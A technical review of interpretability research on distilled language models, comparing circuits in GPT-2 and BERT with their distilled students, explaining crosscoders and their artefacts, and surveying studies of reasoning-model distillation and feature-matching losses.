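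*A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi et al., 2021) lists the layers that DistilBERT took from BERT as 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If DistilGPT-2 followed the same pattern, its layers 2, 3 and 4 began as GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9, which are the layers of the three matched heads. The head numbers agree too, since GPT-2's heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 match DistilGPT-2's heads 2.4, 3.11 and 4.1. If the student had started from random weights, all three head numbers would agree by chance about once in 1,728 times.

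The teacher components without a counterpart in the student also fit this explanation. Head 1.5 and MLP 8 belong to layers that were never copied into the student, so they may have been left out before distillation began. The student's merged MLP, MLP 4, would have started as a copy of the teacher's MLP 9, but it ended up slightly more similar to MLP 10, which was not copied. It may have taken over some of MLP 10's function during distillation.

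The BERT pair fits the pattern less well. Haskins and Adams matched BERT's numeral detection head, 4.2, to DistilBERT's 1.9, and its mover head, 4.0, to 0.0. Copying would have put the teacher's layer 4 into the student's layer 2. Either training moved these functions to earlier layers, or the matching is unreliable because BERT can barely continue these sequences.

The last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT are the best sign of a real change. DistilBERT's was initialized as a copy of BERT's, and their activations have a cosine similarity of 0.93. Ablating this MLP reduces performance on the number task by 77% in BERT but only 5% in DistilBERT. The student seems to have kept the component but relies on it much less.

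Copying can't explain every high score, since GPT-2 and DistilBERT have no common origin and still score 0.77. Judging by the formula, two unrelated sets of coordinates should score much closer to zero. Haskins and Adams attribute the lower score to the models' different architectures and the lack of a teacher–student relationship, but they do not explain why it is still so high. Until someone does, 0.77 is a more sensible baseline for the other scores than zero.

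### A second look at DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also compared two circuits in DistilGPT-2 with those in GPT-2. One performs the names task. The other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32.

The student kept most of the second skill. It gave years in the right range a total probability of 0.75, against 0.86 for GPT-2. In GPT-2, head 9.1 compares the years, and Haskins and Adams identified this same head as the successor head. Its closest match in the student was again 4.1, and the two heads' attention patterns had a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this active remapping, meaning that the student moved a late-layer mechanism into its shallower stack. If the student's layers were copied from GPT-2's, as in DistilBERT, 4.1 started as a copy of 9.1, and the high correlation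 shows that distillation changed it little.

On the names task the student did worse than guessing. In GPT-2, heads called name movers in layers 9 to 11 attend to the right name and copy it to the output. No student head did this. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that a circuit survives distillation if its crucial steps fit within the student's depth, and that this one was too deep. They count 19 of the circuit's 24 heads as missing from the student because those heads are in GPT-2's layers 6 to 11.

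That count assumes that layer 4 of the student corresponds to layer 4 of the teacher. If the student's layers were copied in DistilBERT's pattern, it would have started with three of GPT-2's five name movers and two of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. The student may have lost the skill despite having many of these late heads because every copied layer after the first would initially have received input that lacked the contribution of at least one skipped layer.

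The heads that Haskins and Adams matched on the names task also point to copying. They paired GPT-2's name mover 9.9 with the student's 5.2, and its induction head 5.5 with the student's 3.10, and called the first match loose. The student's two heads would trace back to GPT-2's 11.2 and 7.10, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka list as a name mover and an induction head, respectively.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched head 1.5 in both models on the years task and recovered 56% of the lost performance in GPT-2 and 47% in DistilGPT-2. The student's layer 1 should have come from GPT-2's layer 2, so its head 1.5 would not be a copy of GPT-2's. If the measurement is right, the student learned a new head that does a similar job, and Haskins and Adams were wrong to think that GPT-2's head had no counterpart.

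Neither circuit study includes the obvious control, a six-layer model that starts from the same copied layers and trains without a teacher. If such a model had the same three matched heads, copying would be enough to explain them. Li and colleagues trained models much like this. One started from GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and trained on half of the data that DistilGPT-2 had seen. It predicted held-out text as well as DistilGPT-2 did, with a perplexity of 45.2 against 45.3 (lower is better). After further training on similar text, DistilGPT-2 did somewhat better, with 21.1 against 22.6.

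### Different circuits for the same computation

Even if someone ran that control and the circuits still differed, this would not show that the student computes differently, because circuits from a single network can also differ without any change in the computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this in language models.

In the copying task, each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens and then the first five again, and the model should repeat the target. The researchers drew all the tokens for a prompt from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of the bands. They searched five Pythia models with an automatic method that removes a connection whenever doing so barely changes the output probabilities, and found 75 circuits.

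The models appear to process rare and common tokens in much the same way, although the circuits differed by frequency band and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. When the researchers ran each circuit on the other bands, connections specific to one band helped about as much on all of them. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the computation intact.

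To check that the test could detect differences, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In these models, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The main result is still limited because the test could miss an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points of accuracy, and it did not cover specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component.

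Haskins and Adams ran one search per model for each task. They report that the student's circuit is smaller or organised differently, but part of that difference may come from which circuit the search happened to return. Their measurements of single heads are more reliable. The 88% drop from ablating head 2.4, for example, doesn't depend on what else the search kept, although backup heads could affect it.

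Claims of reorganisation need the kind of test that the Pythia researchers used within one model. For a teacher and a student, that would mean putting the teacher's activations into the student at the matched head, through a fitted linear map if necessary, and checking whether the student then answers as the teacher would. This is easier when the student inherited its teacher's layers, since the two may still share most of their coordinates. Measuring performance with only the selected connections in place would also help. In the Pythia models, keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate, which would hide most differences between circuits.

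*Circuit Distillation* makes a partial comparison by repeating path patching on distilled Llama students, but those students were trained with a loss designed to copy the circuit, so the results don't show what ordinary distillation does.

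## Comparing features with crosscoders

Paulo and Belrose found that two feature dictionaries for the same layer can share as few as 30% of their features, so separate dictionaries for a student and its teacher would be hard to compare. A crosscoder instead learns a single dictionary for both networks, in which every feature has one direction in the student and one in the teacher.

### How a crosscoder works

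The starting point is the sparse autoencoder, whose encoder turns a layer's activations $h$ into feature activations $f$ and whose decoder rebuilds $h$ from the features' directions $d_k$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error between $\hat h$ and $h$, and uses some method to keep most feature activations at zero. Otherwise, the autoencoder could copy the activations without finding useful features.

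Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to several networks. For a student $S$ and a teacher $T$ reading the same text, the encoder adds up the evidence from both, so each feature has a single activation on each token. The decoders are separate:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_S h_S + W_T h_T + b), \qquad \hat h_S = \sum_k f_k\, d_k^S, \qquad \hat h_T = \sum_k f_k\, d_k^T$$

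The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty with weight $\beta$:

$$L = \|h_S - \hat h_S\|^2 + \|h_T - \hat h_T\|^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k \left(\|d_k^S\| + \|d_k^T\|\right)$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, which charges every active feature in proportion to its activation and the lengths of its two directions.

Those lengths also indicate which network uses a feature. The teacher's share is $\|d_k^T\| / (\|d_k^S\| + \|d_k^T\|)$. It is 0.5 for a feature that both use equally, near 1 for one that only the teacher uses, and near 0 for one that only the student uses.

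Suppose the student's layer has two units and the teacher's has three, and their activations on some token are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 2, 0). One feature has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) for the student and (0, 0.5, 0) for the teacher, with no bias. Each network contributes 1 to the sum, so the feature's activation is 2. Its decoder directions are (0.3, 0.4) in the student and (0, 1, 0) in the teacher, and multiplying them by 2 reconstructs both sets of activations exactly. The directions have lengths 0.5 and 1, so both networks have the feature, but it is twice as strong in the teacher, whose share is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

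### Shared features that look exclusive

Most work with crosscoders compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and an obvious aim is to find features that exist only afterwards. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can, in two ways, make many features look new when they are not.

They call the first complete shrinkage. If a feature always fires with the same strength, the penalty shortens its contribution to each network by $\beta/2$, because $a = c - \beta/2$ minimises $(c-a)^2 + \beta a$, where $c$ is the true length of the contribution and $a$ is the length the crosscoder gives it. With $\beta = 1$, the student's contribution in the example falls from 1 to 0.5 and the teacher's from 2 to 1.5, so the teacher's share rises from 0.67 to 0.75. If the student's contribution had been only 0.5,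 the penalty would remove all of it, and the teacher's share would rise from 0.8 to 1. The feature would then look exclusive to the teacher. The student's layer would still contain the feature, but the crosscoder would leave the student's contribution in the reconstruction error.

The second is latent decoupling (a "latent" is a feature in the dictionary). The crosscoder can describe one shared concept with two features, one that writes only to the student and one that writes only to the teacher. In the example, the penalty for the shared feature is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3. The penalties for two separate features are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 2 × 1 = 2, which also total 3, so the loss doesn't favour the single feature. If the concept sometimes fires in one network and not in the other, the two features reconstruct the activations better than the shared one.

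To find out how common these artefacts are, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It contained 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each one, they found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's reconstruction error, where shrinkage would show up, and the multiple that best fitted the base model's reconstruction, where decoupling would. They compared each with the corresponding multiple for the chat model. Most of the features failed this test of whether they were specific to the chat model.

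They recommend BatchTopK as a remedy. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ strongest feature activations, weighted by decoder length, and sets the rest to zero. Because it has no penalty on size, it doesn't push short directions to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also uses two of the limited places, where a shared feature would use one. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found were genuine.

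They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They split the 3,176 features with the highest chat share in the BatchTopK crosscoder into a more and a less chat-specific half. They added each half's contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. On the first nine tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. The same ranking was useless in the L1 crosscoder. Over whole replies, however, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all its features together. A feature-by-feature comparison can therefore miss a large part of what separates two models, even with the better training method.

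### The opposite bias

Removing the penalty leaves a bias in the other direction, towards shared features, because a shared feature reduces two reconstruction errors while taking one place in the dictionary, and an exclusive feature reduces only one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the exclusive features that do appear tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

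For anyone who wants to know whether a student lacks some of its teacher's features, this bias matters more than the L1 artefacts, because it makes the two look more alike than they are. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, proposed a design that reserves places for differences. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Each model can write to and read from only its own part and the shared part:

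$$L = \|h_A - D_A f_{A \cup S}\|^2 + \|h_B - D_B f_{B \cup S}\|^2$$

Here $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the decoders, and $f_{A \cup S}$ holds the activations of A's own features and the shared ones. The full loss also has an auxiliary term. A's own features get no training signal from B's errors, so training does not push them to become shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data, where the right answer was known. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions, of which about 51 belonged only to model A and 51 only to model B, and gave model B a randomly transformed version of the space. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, most clearly when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also produced more false positives, by labeling shared concepts as exclusive or learning features that matched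 no concept. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, in which missing a difference is worse than investigating a spurious one. In a study of distillation, a false positive on the teacher's side would look like something the student had failed to learn.

Real models come without an answer key, so they devised an exclusivity score, which they applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B:

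1. Train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Take a feature's direction in the first model and carry it over with this map.
3. Add the direction to each model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts.
4. Have a third language model rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means that the feature's effect did not carry over at all. Features from the exclusive parts scored 5 more often than the most lopsided features of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The exclusive features included a Qwen feature that pushes answers towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The Qwen feature appeared in every training run, but the Llama feature did not. Most of the exclusive features corresponded to no meaningful difference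 in behaviour.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared features to translate a direction from Llama to Qwen. They started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found by a different method. No single feature closely matched it (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). They picked the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, averaged the corresponding Qwen directions weighted by similarity, and added the result to Qwen's activations. Judging by the sample replies, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. Neither model was distilled from the other, so shared features that work the same way in student and teacher are, like the other kinds of universality, weak evidence of copying.

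In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, the dedicated design tended to produce mirror features, which are near-identical pairs with one feature in each model. The same problem could arise when a student is initialized from a model related to its teacher.

### What DeepSeek-R1's students gained

In early 2025, DeepSeek released several small reasoning models made by fine-tuning existing open models on text from its large model R1. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) studied three of them, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Baek and Tegmark trained a crosscoder for each, pairing the distilled model with the Qwen model it had started from. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features at the middle layer and was trained on 400 million tokens, half of them from R1's reasoning.

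Most features had a share close to 0.5, and their number fell off roughly exponentially on either side. The distilled model's average share was highest for the 14-billion-parameter pair, which may mean that larger students gain more features of their own. Baek and Tegmark had a language model label the 100 features most specific to each distilled model. Some fired when the model expressed doubt about its reasoning, often on the word "wait", and others fired when it checked a calculation.

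To see whether such features cause the reasoning, they picked words that mark a kind of step, such as "Wait", "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "But". They removed features that fired often on these words and had a distilled share above 0.5, then measured each word's logit. It dropped substantially in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models. Some of this contrast follows from how the features were selected, because removing a feature subtracts its direction from the activations, and a share above 0.5 means that the direction is longer in the distilled model.

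The steering results do not have this problem. Adding the direction of one feature made a distilled model think at great length about "What is 5-1?" and check its answer several times. Another direction, which the researchers associate with drawing conclusions, had the opposite effect. Before steering, the model tried several theories when asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48. After steering, it found the difference, checked it and answered.

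It is less certain that these features are new, because Baek and Tegmark used an L1 penalty. They found that some of the features most specific to the base model also fired on reasoning text. They think these features only detect the word "wait", since steering with them did not make the base model correct itself. Latent decoupling would also produce a pair of features that fire on the same text, one specific to each model.

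The study also cannot show that the features came from the teacher, since R1 was not in any of the crosscoders. A student trained on R1's text has to produce "Wait" in the right places, but it might do so with features like R1's or with others that serve the same purpose. The study also tested whether pairs like man–woman and king–queen differ by the same direction. The pairs were more regular in the 14-billion-parameter student than in its base model in every category tested, and mostly less regular in the smallest student than in its base model. These results have the same limitation, because nobody measured how regular the pairs are in R1.

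### Base student, distilled student and teacher in one dictionary

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on three models at once: the teacher, the student before on-policy distillation, and the same student afterwards. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the models that Baek and Tegmark had examined. It had already learned from R1's text, so this was its second distillation.

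The student was distilled from three teachers. JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B is the same student after further reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is its larger sibling, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B differs from the student in both size and reinforcement learning. Each run made one pass over 17,000 mathematics problems in 279 training steps. The crosscoders used BatchTopK at block 14 of the student's 28 blocks, with 32,768 features and about 50 active per token.

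They measured how much each feature belongs to each model by the model's share of the feature's decoder length, adjusted for the models' different widths. A feature that all three models use equally has a share of one third for each. They count a model as dominating a feature when its share is above 0.5.

#### The swap readout

Decoder shares show which features a model has, but not how often it uses them. Training could change when the student's features fire without changing their directions. An ordinary crosscoder can't show such a change because it gives each feature a single activation shared by all the models. Minder and colleagues described this limitation as an open problem.

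It does not work to feed the crosscoder only one version of the student, in that version's own slot, and leave the other student slot empty. The student's activations before and after distillation differ by only 7–12%, so training does little to determine how much each of the two encoders contributes, and the split stays close to its random starting point.

Suppose a student's activation is a single number, 10 before distillation and 11 after. If a feature's encoder weights for the two versions are 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11 = 10.1. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would give 10.9, which is nearly the same, so training barely distinguishes the two cases. But when each version's contribution is computed separately, the first pair of weights gives 9 before distillation and 1.1 after, as if the feature had almost vanished, while the second gives 1 and 9.9, as if it had just appeared.

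Yu and colleagues' solution, the swap readout, puts the same version of the student in both student slots and leaves the teacher's activation in place. In the example this gives 10 before and 11 after, whichever weights training happened to produce. In general, the input to a feature for version $s$ of the student is

$$a_s = (W_B + W_O)\,h_s + W_T h_T + b$$

where $W_B$ and $W_O$ are the encoders for the student before and after distillation. Subtracting the values for two versions leaves $(W_B + W_O)(h_{s'} - h_s)$, so the teacher's term cancels. Yu and colleagues prove that no other weighting of the two slots both removes the arbitrary part and agrees with the ordinary reading when the two versions are identical. The problem was serious in practice. In the own-slot reading of their crosscoders, the arbitrary part was at least as large as the meaningful one, and only about a third of the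 active features matched those from the swap readout.

#### What changed and what did not

The accuracies in the table are averages over three sets of competition mathematics problems. The student started at 41.6%.

| Teacher | Student after distillation | Teacher's accuracy | Features the teacher dominates | Frequent features whose firing rate changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL 1.5B | 56.6% | 60.5% | 0 | 98.2% |
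| Skywork 7B | 49.4% | 71.1% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.5% | 62.0% | 30 | 99.4% |

The distilled student dominated no feature in any setting. Across three million held-out tokens, no feature that fired at least ten times in one version of the student was silent in the other. On the 42 and 30 features that the larger teachers dominated, the student's share averaged 0.19 before and after distillation, and its share of any one feature changed by no more than 0.015. Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation reweights features the student already shares with its teacher and does not pass on features specific to the teacher.

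Each of these tests could miss a feature that the student learned from the teacher. The swap readout keeps the teacher's activation in its slot, so a feature that the teacher's activation alone can switch on fires in both readings and can never count as gained. The 42 and 30 features come from a list of features that the teacher dominates. That list would exclude any feature the student had fully acquired, because student and teacher would then each have about half of its decoder length. The best evidence against such transfers is that the student's decoder shares have matching distributions before and after distillation. A feature that the distilled student and the teacher had but the original student lacked would stand out in that comparison.

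The student also had few relevant features to learn. The features that the larger teachers dominated respond to film titles, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts, along with some mathematical markup. Most of these are of little use for the mathematics problems the student was trained on. Where distillation worked best, the teacher was derived from the student and had no features of its own. With the R1-Distill teacher, distillation barely changed the student, whose output probabilities differed from the original student's by a KL divergence of only 0.008, against 0.085 in the JustRL setting. So none of the three settings combines a teacher that has many relevant features with a student that learned most of what the teacher could do.

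The changes in use are small but not random. In the JustRL setting, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after distillation, and it fires 34% less often in the teacher than in the original student. A feature for "So" and "Therefore" dropped by 35% (36% in the teacher), and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" rose by 42% (52% in the teacher). Features for such words, which mark a turn or a next step in reasoning, made up 0.4% of the dictionary but 12% of the 50 features that changed most. Teacher and student also disagreed most at these words, with a KL divergence about three times the average. These features made up 4% of the 50 that changed most with the Skywork teacher and none with the R1-Distill teacher.

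*What Do Students Learn?* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers, using a different method. Networks trained without a teacher learned many features that appear in only a few examples, while teachers learned fewer of these and used their features more often. Distilled students closely followed the teacher's pattern, but using features as often as the teacher does not establish that they have the same features.

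#### Testing whether the reweighting matters

Before on-policy distillation, developers often fine-tune the student briefly on text from the teacher. This warm-up usually helps, and a natural explanation is that it gives the student features that on-policy distillation cannot. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation with a different pair, Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning as the teacher. Their warm-up used 704 of the teacher's correct solutions. The student solved 9.7% of the competition problems before training, 17.6% after on-policy distillation alone, 18.9% after the warm-up alone, and 22.0% after the warm-up followed by distillation.

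The warm-up added no features that the crosscoders could detect. In a crosscoder of the student before and after the warm-up, every share stayed near 0.5. In crosscoders that paired the student with the teacher, 24 features had a teacher share above 0.8 before the warm-up and 25 did after it. The warm-up did change how often the student used its features. Across features, it moved firing rates about 46% as far as distillation did in the same direction. More than half of its total change lay outside that direction, including changes to features for conversation format and mathematical notation. This part mostly remained after the distillation that followed.

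The researchers then intervened on the students' activations. While the directly distilled student was writing, they ran the original and the warmed-up student on the same text and took the difference between their feature activations at each token. They used the student's decoder to convert this difference into a direction, which they added to the distilled student's activations at block 14. For the student that had been through the warm-up, they subtracted the same difference. As a control, they shuffled the difference among the features, so that the changes applied to the wrong ones. Accuracies differ a little from those above because the students wrote under a shorter length limit.

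| Student | Unmodified | Warm-up's change added or removed | Shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled directly (change added) | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Distilled after the warm-up (change removed) | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

Adding the change brought the directly distilled student almost to the accuracy of the warmed-up one, and removing it took away most of the benefit. Both effects are 2.7 points, with 95% intervals of 0.5 to 6.0 for adding and 0.4 to 5.3 for removing. This is limited evidence, since it comes from 100 problems and one training run of each kind. The shuffled change was also somewhat smaller than the real one, at 4.5% of the activation's size against 6.2%. These particular features probably produce the benefit of the warm-up, but the result does not show that turning a fixed set of features up or down would be enough, because the warmed-up student ran alongside and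 supplied a new correction at every token.

#### How much could the crosscoder have missed?

The dictionaries left much of the variance unexplained, so they could have missed a new feature. In the first three settings they explained 81–82% of the variance in the student's activations and as little as 75.5% in the teacher's. In the Qwen3 pair they left about a quarter of the student's variance unexplained. These gaps are much larger than the change that distillation made, which was 7–12% in length but only about 0.5–1.4% in squared terms, the scale on which variance is measured.

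Yu and colleagues reply that the swap readout reconstructs the distilled student as well as the original one. In the JustRL setting, the explained share was 0.814 for the distilled student and 0.817 for the original, a difference of 0.003. But the expected loss would also be about 0.003 if the dictionary had entirely missed a new feature that made up a fifth of the whole change in that setting. The bias towards shared features also favours their conclusion. They used an ordinary crosscoder, not the dedicated design, and trained it on two almost identical versions of the student.

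These results all come from one middle layer. The study gives fairly good evidence that a short on-policy distillation between models that are already closely related does not rebuild that layer in the student. Students that start further from their teachers, or layers nearer the output, could behave differently.

### When fine-tuning does add features

Training on another model's text does seem able to add features under some conditions. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written to problems from a set of 47,000 in mathematics. They trained second copies of both models on the same problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer and no solutions to imitate. For each base model, they then built a crosscoder pairing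 it with each of its trained versions, and one covering all three models.

Most features were shared in every comparison. But the models trained on written solutions had many features with a share above 0.8, and some close to 1. A fair number of the base model's features had also nearly disappeared in these models. Reinforcement learning produced few new features and removed few old ones. Most of the new features appeared early in fine-tuning and were still among the 50 most specific at the end. Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

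The contrast with Yu and colleagues' warm-up is sharp, because both fine-tuned a student on a stronger model's mathematics solutions:

| | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues' warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the solutions | 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | The 4-billion-parameter teacher used for distillation afterwards |
| Training examples | Up to 47,000 | 704 |
| What training could change | All weights | Small add-on matrices (LoRA) |
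| Crosscoder | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
| Features specific to the trained student | Many | None |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the solutions, since their warm-up imitates the same teacher on the same kind of problem as the distillation that follows. The amount of training seems at least as likely a cause. The L1 penalty probably contributes too, though it can't be the whole explanation, because the crosscoders for reinforcement learning had the same penalty and showed few new features. But the shrinkage it causes makes a weaker feature look absent, so it would produce more false discoveries in a model that had moved further from its base. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times that of their reinforcement learning, so part of the contrast between the two methods may also come from how far each moved the weights.

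Some of the new features are probably real. Using the more reliable BatchTopK method, Minder and colleagues found genuine chat-only features, including ones for requests the model should refuse and for false statements by the user. Shi and colleagues describe the new features in their models as closely replicating the teacher's reasoning traces. But they did not include their 32-billion-parameter teacher in the crosscoders, so nobody knows whether these features resemble the teacher's. Baek and Tegmark's study lacks the same comparison.

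Shi and colleagues' reinforcement learning results fit the idea that training mostly changes how a model uses the features it has. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B that were stronger after reinforcement learning on questions from five different subjects. Removing these features made the trained model fail 14–46% of the questions that only it had answered correctly. Strengthening them in the base model let it answer 21–38% of the same questions. The size of the effect is again hard to judge, because the base model had failed all of these multiple-choice questions, so any disturbance that changed its answers would have got some right. Shi and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen features, like the shuffled one in the warm-up experiment, which would show how many correct answers to expect from such a disturbance.

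## Training students to match the teacher's hidden layers

Ordinary distillation doesn't constrain a student's hidden layers, and in the crosscoder studies on-policy distillation mostly changed how often the student used features it already had. One way to pass on more of the teacher is to add a loss term that matches the student's hidden layers to the teacher's. Researchers have done this since 2014, mostly to make small networks more accurate. It usually makes the student's layers more similar to the teacher's. But it passes on the teacher's way of computing only if training also controls how the student produces those activations and how its later layers use them, and most feature-matching losses control neither.

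### What each loss makes agree

In the formulas below, $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the activations of a student layer and a teacher layer on one input. The matrices $H_S$ and $H_T$ hold these activations for many inputs, one row per input, with each column's mean subtracted.

The oldest of these losses is the hint loss of Romero and colleagues:

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|h_T - r(h_S)\|^2$$

Here $r$ is the learned map between the two layers, usually called a projector. If the loss is zero, the student's layer contains all the information in the teacher's layer, though perhaps in another form and alongside other information. The loss doesn't constrain how the student computes it. In one experiment they matched the eleventh layer of a thin student to the second layer of its teacher, so the student used eleven layers to produce what the teacher produced in two. They used the hint only to pretrain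 the student. Once the layers up to the matched one had learned to predict the teacher's activations, they dropped the hint and trained the whole network on labels and the teacher's outputs, which left the matched layer free to change. The student classified 91.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 90.2% for a teacher with more than three times as many parameters.

Attention maps keep much less of the activations. A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, one per channel, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the image. In 2016 Sergey Zagoruyko and Nikos Komodakis proposed squaring the activations $F$, adding them up over the channels $c$, and matching the single grid that results:

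$$L_{\text{att}} = \left\|\frac{Q_S}{\|Q_S\|} - \frac{Q_T}{\|Q_T\|}\right\|, \qquad Q_j = \sum_c F_{cj}^2$$

This makes the student active in the same parts of the image as the teacher, even if the two respond to different features there. The equivalent in a transformer is to match the teacher's attention weights, which set how much each attention head takes from each token.

Relational losses compare pairs of examples. If $K = HH^\top$ holds the dot products between all pairs, one version is

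$$L_{\text{rel}} = \left\|\frac{K_S}{\|K_S\|_F} - \frac{K_T}{\|K_T\|_F}\right\|_F^2 = 2\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})$$

The second equality follows from expanding the square, so this loss is the CKA loss under another name. It needs no projector. The Procrustes loss is stricter:

$$L_{\text{Proc}} = \mathrm{tr}\,K_S + \mathrm{tr}\,K_T - 2\,\|H_S^\top H_T\|_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $H_S^\top H_T$. The loss is zero only if $K_S = K_T$, in which case the student's layer is a rotated copy of the teacher's at the same scale.

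Contrastive distillation works on the last hidden layer and trains a classifier to decide whether a student activation and a teacher activation came from the same image. It turns each activation into a vector of length 1 with a learned linear map, giving $r_S$ and $r_T$, and estimates the probability of a match as

$$m = \frac{e^{r_T\cdot r_S/\tau}}{e^{r_T\cdot r_S/\tau} + N/M}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, $M$ is the number of training images and $N$ is the number of mismatched pairs shown for each matched one. The student learns to make $m$ high for matched pairs and low for the others. It therefore has to preserve whatever distinguishes one image from another in the teacher's layer, but the two layers can still look quite different, because each has its own learned map.

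Jacobian matching has a similar purpose but doesn't use hidden layers. It adds $\|J_S(x) - J_T(x)\|^2$ to the ordinary distillation loss, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ lists how much each output changes when each input value changes slightly. This trains the student to react to small changes in each pixel as the teacher does.

In *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared most of these losses on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The first pair below is two ResNets, and the second is two networks with quite different designs.

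| What the student learned from | ResNet-8×4 (teacher ResNet-32×4) | MobileNet-V2 (teacher VGG-13) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 72.5% | 64.6% |
| Teacher's outputs | 73.3% | 67.4% |
| Hints | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Attention maps | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| Dot products between examples | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| CKA on hidden layers | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Contrastive distillation | 75.5% | 69.7% |

For the mismatched pair, training with hints or attention maps worked worse than training with no teacher. Direct matching can also lower accuracy when the teacher and student belong to the same architecture family. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025) reports that a small vision transformer's accuracy fell from 74.86% to 74.52% when it had to match the features of a larger one. These results show which losses are useful for training, but not how the students compute.

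### What a projector can absorb

Suppose a teacher's layer holds two unrelated features, each with variance 1. The student holds the first at full strength and the second at a hundredth of its strength. A projector that multiplies the second by 100 brings the hint loss to zero, even though the CKA between the two layers is only 0.71. The developers discard the projector after training, so the student's later layers receive the second feature at only a hundredth of its strength in the teacher.

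*Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* proves that, apart from special cases, a projector loss of zero guarantees equal dot products in student and teacher only if the projector preserves lengths and angles, which ordinary training does not ensure.

*RAPID* calls the problem dilution. For a linear projector $W$, the gradient that reaches the student is proportional to $W^\top(W h_S - h_T)$, so the projector affects both the size of the error and the direction in which the student moves to reduce it. The projector and the student keep adjusting to each other, and some of the agreement ends up in the projector, which developers discard. The paper proposes projecting the teacher's activations down to the student's width with a fixed matrix of random signs, which roughly preserves distances between points. Because this matrix never changes, only the student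 can reduce the loss.

The algebra is sound, but the experiments barely test whether dilution matters. When the students matched only the residual stream, average accuracy with random and learned projections differed by at most 0.15 percentage points. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that mostly offer four options, and the Gemma students scored 24–28% on them, which is close to guessing. The similarity scores were also mixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, learned projectors raised the students' CKA with the teacher, the opposite of dilution, and projecting the teacher's features instead of the student's worked less well. A likely reason is that, without a projector, the student's last layer has to both supply features to its own classifier and reproduce the teacher's coordinates.

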